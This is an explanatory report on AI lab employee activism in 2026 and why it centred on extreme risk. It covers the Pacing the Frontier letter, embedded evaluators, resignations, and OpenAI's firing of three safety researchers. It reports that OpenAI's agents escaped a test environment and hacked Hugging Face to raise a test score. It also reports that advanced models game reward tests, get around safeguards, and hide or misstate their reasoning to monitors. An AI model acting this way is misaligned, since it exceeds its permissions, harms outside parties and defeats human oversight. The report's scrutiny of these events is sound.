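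In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to score higher on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported that OpenAI also shut down the unreleased research model involved. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach might have met OpenAI's own definition of a critical risk.

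Employees also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In June, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. The two worries are connected. An agent with the wrong aims can break into another company during a test, and if it is also helping to design the next model, it might pass those aims on before anyone notices.

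### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They gave three reasons: companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

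An open letter from AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total passed 1,300 by September. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the first evening's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
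|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask seems to have calculated Google's share from the size of DeepMind alone. The 199 signatures come to about 0.1% of everyone at Google's parent company. The share of Anthropic's staff who signed was about twice the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven petition in 2018, though Anthropic's staff signed something their chief executive had also signed.

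Besides Amodei, the signatories at Anthropic included the co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed. So did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nobody prominent from xAI signed. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Neel Nanda, who had all changed employers since 2022, were also signatories.

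OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

The wording helped attract so many people because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone could sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary or that AI might kill everyone. Several signatories went much further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

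Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a warning by praising the bridge's benefits for commuters. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. But a blunter text would probably have had fewer signatures and perhaps no company endorsements.

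### Was this pressure from below?

"Pacing the Frontier" addressed the government and asked nothing of its signatories' employers. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and Anthropic had already asked for much the same thing in June. The case therefore fails most of the tests that point to staff influence at Google in 2018.

The companies also had their own reasons to want what the statement proposed. A common rule would hold back their competitors as well. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, mentioned that an agreement between rivals to limit their progress might break competition law. The companies would therefore need the government's help even if they all wanted to slow down. The government had also already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer and OpenAI to delay part of a launch, and the companies may have preferred predictable rules to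 such interventions.

However, an ordinary employee may have coined the term "pacing", which both chief executives were soon using. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits the term to Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. The letter puts the number of signatories at OpenAI at 394.

The signatures may also have made caution easier for managers. A company that delays a model risks losing ambitious researchers to a faster rival. After July, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI knew that hundreds of their employees, including many of the most senior, were willing to prepare for a slowdown. That willingness is more like permission than pressure, but it could still affect what a company does.

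Outsiders can't see how the text changed before publication. Employees may have wanted to ask their own companies to slow down and accepted a request to the government instead, or executives may have helped write the text from the start. The significance of OpenAI's part in the drafting depends on which of these happened.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. It was evening, Pacific time, and already 9 September in Europe (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He built models rather than working on a safety team, and had the kind of skill that companies find hardest to replace.

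Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they expected any other winner to be less careful.

The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* covers Coxon's proposals. He thought the Hugging Face breach had made an agreement between American companies on the pace of AI development more likely. He said preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He urged other researchers to consider whether they were prepared to start advanced training runs without fully understanding the resulting systems, and whether to keep quiet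 or push for different conditions.

Two of his former colleagues backed him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who led another of its research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people were more concerned, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

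Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. So the number was not new, but this time the head of alignment research at a leading company gave it in support of someone who had just accused that company of recklessness.

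The posts reached far more people than earlier resignations. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put their audience at 100 million within two days, and paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received in 2024. The posts also drew lawmakers' attention. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, names the Hugging Face breach as one cause of Coxon's decision. Public attention therefore began with the breach, and the resignation greatly increased it.

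Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They disagreed about whether anyone gains if a careful company stops while others continue. Amodei's response made the resignation unusually hard for critics to dismiss, but it also limited what Coxon could achieve by exposing the danger, because more evidence may not change the mind of a chief executive who already accepts that the risk is real and still thinks his company should keep building.

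### Amodei's essay and the promise of embedded evaluators

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

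Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

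He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" check whether it follows its safety practices and promises, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
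3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Embedded evaluators address a weakness of all the frameworks, under which the companies had mostly judged for themselves whether they kept their promises. An assessor with an employee's access might learn that managers overruled a warning during training, which someone who can only test the finished model may never discover. But the companies still choose whom to let in, and assessors can't necessarily stop the problems they report. Amodei also made the promise in an essay, not in the RSP, so its legal force was unclear.

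### How much of this the staff caused

The order of events from June to September rules out some claims and leaves others open.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and staff actions | Company steps |
|---|---|---|
| June | None | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it |
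| Late August | METR reports on the breach | OpenAI starts training a model more powerful than Astra; Anthropic pauses some riskier training |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | None |
| 12 September | None | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators |
| Late September | Further incidents involving OpenAI's agents | OpenAI pauses training again |

According to Altman, the breach caused OpenAI's first pause, which he was already describing when the statement came out. After finding similar but less serious incidents of its own, Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. The incidents explain these decisions well enough. Nolan suggests that growing concern among employees also contributed, which is plausible, but neither company is known to have paused because staff demanded it.

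The evidence linking the July statement to Amodei's essay is stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced its pause, it wrote that senior leaders and many employees had signed the statement, and that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute. Amodei's essay takes its title from the statement and links to it. Anthropic announced the pause about a week before Coxon resigned, so it was already planning to say something. His resignation may have made the essay earlier or more forceful, though Amodei did not name it among his two reasons.

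Neither the July signatories nor Coxon in his posts had asked for embedded evaluators. The promise of them was more likely modelled on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records, and METR's report in August revealed how large the incident was. Amodei links to that report and names METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact with METR. If the investigation did inspire the promise, some of OpenAI's safety staff influenced it by doing their jobs well, without protesting.

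The pauses also disappointed some former employees. Steven Adler, who had criticised OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework, told Fortune that companies needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of occasional decisions to slow down. He said they also had to use the time gained to build serious controls, which he thought were still missing. OpenAI had started training its more powerful model on 28 August, less than six weeks after disclosing the breach.

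### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and alignment, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the breach. A week later they published their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders.

Korbak posted that a manager had told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.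 He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

The letter gives more detail about each case:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, but the company was still developing them while the investigation was under way.
- Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models easy to monitor. He said he had discussed this with directors and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
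- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked for its removal, but the IT department had not acted. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

The three also denied giving The Information the material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had hurt their own work on limiting such designs.

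OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their letter. It gave no details because it generally kept employment matters private. OpenAI denied firing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns.

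Both accounts could be partly true, as with Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. An investigator working with an outside organisation on an urgent case might well share something that a policy forbids, and a company might enforce that policy more strictly against someone whose warnings it finds tiresome. The researchers' account is specific enough for OpenAI to rebut, and OpenAI's public answer was general. But Korbak and his colleagues were defending their reputations, and OpenAI may have had legal reasons to say little. To judge between the accounts, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

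The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. If employees don't know which conversations with an outside assessor can get them fired, the cautious ones will have fewer of those conversations. California's SB 53 might not reassure them, since its special protection covers reports to public authorities and superiors but not to an organisation like METR.

Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with three recommendations.

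1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside assessors and not use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

2. OpenAI should preserve people's ability to monitor its best models. Researchers do this partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. That only works if the written reasoning matches what the model is really doing. The three wanted OpenAI and other companies to avoid any development that made monitoring harder for as long as they relied on it for safety. OpenAI agreed that this required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. That is weaker than a promise to hold back even if competitors don't.

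3. OpenAI should protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and explain clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it encouraged debate and that many of its researchers already worked with outside organisations, but it did not set out the rules in its reply.

In response to the letter, OpenAI publicly restated its promise about assessors, as the three had asked, but they did not get their jobs back. It is less clear that they changed OpenAI's plans, because the company must have started earlier to be finalising contracts on 9 October.

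Their case also suggests that scarce skills do not always protect alignment researchers. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Nine weeks later, it fired the person credited with the term and two people who had helped investigate its most serious safety incident. Wang wrote in her post that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances, and warned that others would follow unless employees took a stand.

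### Staff who wanted to stop training

By late November some employees wanted much more than tools for a future slowdown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

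The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around their safeguards. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning or to write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This matches Korbak's warning, although the sources did not necessarily agree with him about what OpenAI should do.

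Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only. This would reduce the risk of customers misusing them, but it wouldn't prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

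Several of the article's two dozen sources, all anonymous, said they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq five days before the article appeared, so staff had a new reason to wonder about pressure from investors. Two dozen sources can show that some people inside a company hold a view, but not how many, and some of these sources may have worked elsewhere.

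### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. In recent months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

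The announcement came six days after the November report on staff fears, but that report can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already decided on it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Earlier arguments inside the company might have caused the delay, especially as Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but he did not credit them.

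The newsletter also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when training begins. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal trouble. Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem if Anthropic lets them see its training schedule and report on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

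The transfer of staff may matter more than the six-week pause in training. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 because it gave safety work too little computing power and attention, and a company that moves well over 100 engineers into safety and related work is changing its priorities in the way he wanted. The transfer also means more employees can notice if the company breaks a promise. Whether the engineers stay in those jobs after training resumes will show how lasting the change is.

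Anthropic was also testing a waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it waits 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time, and it decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on every leading developer.

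He proposed letting the authorities block the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. That is close to the pause pledge Anthropic had dropped from its RSP nine months earlier, except that it would also bind competitors and a government would enforce it. Amodei said Anthropic hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

In the same essay Amodei repeated his claim that recruits improve other companies' behaviour by telling them why they chose Anthropic, and said this worked "almost without fail". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but argued that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever practice it values. A rival that hears the same explanation repeatedly may therefore overestimate how much the practice affects hiring.

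### Pressure from outside the companies

Former employees and their allies kept asking companies to do more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) gave the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Daniel Kokotajlo works. The group called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated an international slowdown. Lifland thought an American slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

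Others suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. His objection is stronger for fixed costs such as audits than for a waiting period, which would mainly affect the few companies with the most advanced models.

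Altman and Greg Brockman published their own appeal on 30 November, asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two companies were now asking for laws to restrain them, but Congress had passed none eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* said the Democrats' victories in the November elections had made safety legislation more likely.

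The staff who spoke to Axios may have more influence on that legislation than on their employers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from them directly, and that Senator Brian Schatz thought it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Public testimony would give legislators details that they can't get from a petition, but employees would have to give up their anonymity to provide it. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had fired three researchers in a dispute partly about their contacts with outside safety organisations.

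## Why the pressure centred on extreme risk rather than bias or liability

The employees members of Congress hoped to hear from in late 2026 were worried about losing control of AI, as were most of the people who had left OpenAI in protest since 2024. Far fewer AI employees have campaigned publicly against biased models, and hardly any have asked their employer to accept more liability for the harm it causes.

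### How far the pattern holds

| Subject | Google and Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | "Pacing the Frontier" | Resignations of 2024, Right to Warn letter, "Pacing the Frontier", letter from three dismissed researchers | "Pacing the Frontier", Coxon's resignation |
| Military use and surveillance | Project Maven, DeepMind letter of 2024, two letters and a union campaign in 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided", Kalinowski's resignation | None known |
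| Bias and harm to users | Petitions over the ethics council and Timnit Gebru | Disputes over advertising, adult content and a police referral | None known |
| Copyright | None known | Balaji's resignation | None known |
| Employees' own rights | Walkout of 2018 | Exit agreements | Non-disparagement terms |

Employee pressure has centred on extreme risk at Anthropic and among OpenAI's safety staff, but much less at Google, an older company. Google employees have mostly protested about military work. About 2,700 of them also signed the petition supporting Timnit Gebru, more than 13 times as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first evening.

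The public record may also understate pressure over bias, because staff can settle some disputes about bias by measurement, which they can't do with disputes about human extinction. If a model marks down women's job applications, a colleague can measure the error and perhaps fix it before release, and nobody has to resign.

### Worried people sought the jobs

People may have joined these companies because they feared an AI catastrophe. If so, safety staff would likely have held their views before they arrived, and their priorities would likely differ from those of AI researchers in general.

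Many of them came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says the movement has heavily influenced AI safety research because it treats reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as a moral priority. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on its web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on reputation. They also found that a fairly small group had gained a lot of influence over policy, and that its members risked all thinking alike.

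The community also guides people into jobs. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in effective altruism, published *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in 2023. Since an update in August 2024, the guide has listed work on responsible scaling policies among the roles that could do most to reduce catastrophic risk. The charity is much warier of jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI. It also says employees can act as a company's "conscience" by organising complaints, blowing the whistle or resigning, though it expects this to make no difference in many cases. MATS, a training programme with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took 446 fellows in four years and reports that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security.

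Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, has worked in several parts of this network. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement, but reports that Anthropic has so many other ties to it that mapping them all is hard.

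AI researchers in general have different priorities from those who pressed companies about extreme risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently written papers on AI. When asked in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most, only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.5% named bias. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

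The authors treat the 3.4% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the safety community's focus, but the figure depends on how they sorted the answers. They made separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, about the same as bias, privacy and inequality combined. Both totals are upper limits, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

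A researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about other harms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half also thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. Even so, safety staff probably differ from other researchers more in which risks they prioritise than in which they think possible.

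Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The organisers had invited people who worked on the subject, so the group was bound to be worried, but AI companies recruit many of their safety staff from the same circles.

Effective altruism may not be the only influence on who joined these companies. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People who think it will never arrive have little reason to join a company founded to build it, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have attracted worried people even if the movement had not existed. Women were about twice as likely as men to name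 bias (8% against 4%), so a mostly male technical team might also raise the subject less often.

Employees may also have become worried after they joined. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who read them, or perhaps only worried people read them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in industry as in universities, so working for a company doesn't seem to change someone's priorities by itself. But "industry" includes many firms that don't build systems like Claude or ChatGPT, and the survey was two years before the Hugging Face breach gave employees a new reason to worry.

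People outside the safety community can also share the concerns behind the frameworks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though with only 26.8%. Biological weapons and hacking are two of the main dangers the frameworks cover.

### Companies broke up their ethics teams

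The big technology companies once had organised advocates for reducing bias. Several of these advocates' teams disappeared shortly before the first frameworks came out, which could explain why protests over bias faded after the Gebru petition.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. According to 80 Level, a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft told them over a video call that it was disbanding the team. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that this was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, while Microsoft was leading the push to bring AI tools to the public. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. Twitter laid off nearly all of its ethical AI team that November, just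 after Elon Musk bought the company.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and most of the people who left the ethics team in 2022 moved to other jobs in the company. In a statement quoted in Meyer's *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), Microsoft said that people in the product teams were now "accountable for ensuring we put our A.I. principles into practice". This could improve products more effectively, since those people are there when colleagues make decisions. But they report to product managers and no longer have a team leader to speak for them, so they are less likely to organise a protest.

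OpenAI's experience counts against this explanation. It also broke up teams that worked on extreme risk, in May and October 2024, and its critics became louder. Several of them could speak more freely after they left. Ethics researchers who lost their jobs could speak too, and Gebru did. The cuts to ethics teams also can't explain much about Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither is known to have broken up a comparable team before publishing its framework. The cuts may be better evidence of how little bargaining power ethics staff already had.

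### Bias and injury have courts and regulators

When a product harms someone in a way the law forbids, the victim can sue or complain to a regulator, so employees needn't lead the campaign. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, after licensing talks failed. Steiner notes in *Fair Use Friction in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the newspaper claimed to have lost subscriptions, licensing income and advertising. Someone who fears that a future model will help start a pandemic has not yet suffered a loss, so a court would probably dismiss the case.

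If this is right, staff should protest mainly about things that are legal, and they mostly have. Google was free to work on Maven and to build a censored search engine, OpenAI was free to sell advertising, and the Pentagon's contracts allowed "lawful" uses. The Right to Warn letter likewise complained that whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts. The Google walkout of 2018 is at most a partial exception. Sexual harassment was already illegal, but forced arbitration had kept employees' claims out of court, and the protest helped end that practice.

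However, the law on bias often depends on insiders for evidence. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that a model lowered her score, and she can't easily compare it with other people's scores, but an engineer at the company can. The existence of a law may explain why outsiders manage without a staff campaign, but it gives an engineer who has seen such evidence no reason to keep quiet. It may even make speaking up safer, since California already protected employees who reported illegal discrimination.

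Events in 2026 are also weak evidence against the idea that employees went public only because they had nowhere else to go. California's SB 53 gave some employees a legal way to report catastrophic risks, yet the largest protests over extreme risk came afterwards. The evidence is weak because the law was new and its protections narrow.

### Suchir Balaji's complaint about copyright

Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had helped collect the data for OpenAI's models, left the company in August 2024 after nearly four years. That October he told the New York Times that he had left because he believed OpenAI was breaking copyright law and had come to think chatbots did more harm than good (Fortune, 2024). Ed Newton-Rex had resigned from Stability AI, which makes image and music generators, over a similar objection about copyright the year before. No other researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google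 DeepMind is known to have resigned publicly over liability.

Balaji also published a legal analysis on his website, which Legal Dive describes. A model rarely produces text that closely matches what it learned from, but the company copies other people's work to train it. American law allows such copying without permission if it counts as "fair use". Courts decide this case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the company took and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji applied the test to ChatGPT and concluded that fair use probably didn't protect OpenAI, though OpenAI maintains that it does.

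The former OpenAI researcher was most concerned about chatbots' effect on the market. In remarks quoted in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024), he argued that they were ruining the businesses and websites whose work had trained them. The newspaper contrasted this harm with more distant fears about AI and wrote that he considered the threats "more immediate".

Balaji could not have sued OpenAI himself, because the work it copied wasn't his, but others were already suing. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers named him in a filing as someone who might have relevant documents. His knowledge could therefore have helped decide a case, whereas no court was hearing one about loss of control over AI. Police found him dead in his San Francisco flat on 26 November. The medical examiner's office ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play,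 according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI is not known to have changed how it trained its models because of his complaint.

### What each demand costs the company

A limit on what future models may do costs a company nothing until a model approaches it, while accepting liability can cost money straight away. Managers will therefore probably resist demands about extreme risk less than demands about liability, as long as the danger seems distant.

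Suppose that a pause would cost a company $1 billion, that its models have a 2% chance of triggering one this year, and that accepting liability for injured users would cost $50 million a year. Promising to pause then has an expected cost of $20 million, less than the cost of accepting liability. Once the chance of triggering a pause reaches 50%, the expected cost is $500 million, ten times the cost of liability.

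Anthropic's pause pledge roughly fits this pattern. The company made it when the higher thresholds seemed far away and dropped it when they seemed close. The pledge's subject was the same, but it was likely to be harder for the company to keep by then, though other things had also changed.

Other demands also fared better when they were cheap, whatever their subject.

| Subject | Cheap demands that companies granted | Expensive demands that companies refused |
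|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | Contracts that allow criticism, anonymous reporting at Anthropic | More computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team |
| Other subjects | An end to Project Maven, the removal of Kay Coles James from Google's ethics council | Alternatives to advertising in ChatGPT, a refusal of classified military work at Google |

There are exceptions. OpenAI reportedly shelved its plan for adult content, which could have made money, though investors also disliked it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted expensive delays to their training. Leaders at both companies supported the delays by then, and OpenAI had just had serious incidents, so staff pressure may not have been the reason.

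Some critics argue that companies benefit from talk of extreme risk, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects several versions of this claim. They say such talk attracts investors by making a company's technology sound powerful, and lets executives ask for regulation of hypothetical dangers while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for "Pacing the Frontier" fits this view, because the statement required nothing of either company immediately. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that dealt with these dangers, and later dismissed three of the researchers who worked on them. Managers seem to welcome warnings about extreme risk until the warnings cost the company money or embarrass it.

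The cost to a company of meeting a demand better explains whether the demand succeeds than why employees make it. In November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic asked their companies to stop training new models, which they would not have done if they chose demands mainly because they expected to win.

### What employees stand to lose

Employees who own shares have a reason not to encourage lawsuits against their company, because damages reduce its value. Liability is mainly the job of the company's lawyers, whose duty of confidentiality prevents them from campaigning about it in public. Human extinction would kill the employees too, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it.

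Employees with valuable shares chose to protest about extreme risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his shares to do it. The financial part of this explanation does not easily account for that, because someone who cared mostly about their shares would oppose a pause far more strongly than a lawsuit. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion. If a court orders the company to pay $1 billion, its value might fall by 0.2%, and the employee loses about $10,000. If a pause lets a competitor take the lead and the company's value falls by 10%, the employee loses $500,000.

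Money can still deter employees from speaking out. 80,000 Hours warns that some stay longer than they think they should because of "golden handcuffs", pay that rewards them for not leaving. That would discourage protest on any subject, so it doesn't explain why extreme risk got more attention than liability. Employees can also have unselfish reasons to care about the share price. Many of Anthropic's staff say they will give away much of their wealth, and a higher price means more money for their causes, some of which deal with AI risk.

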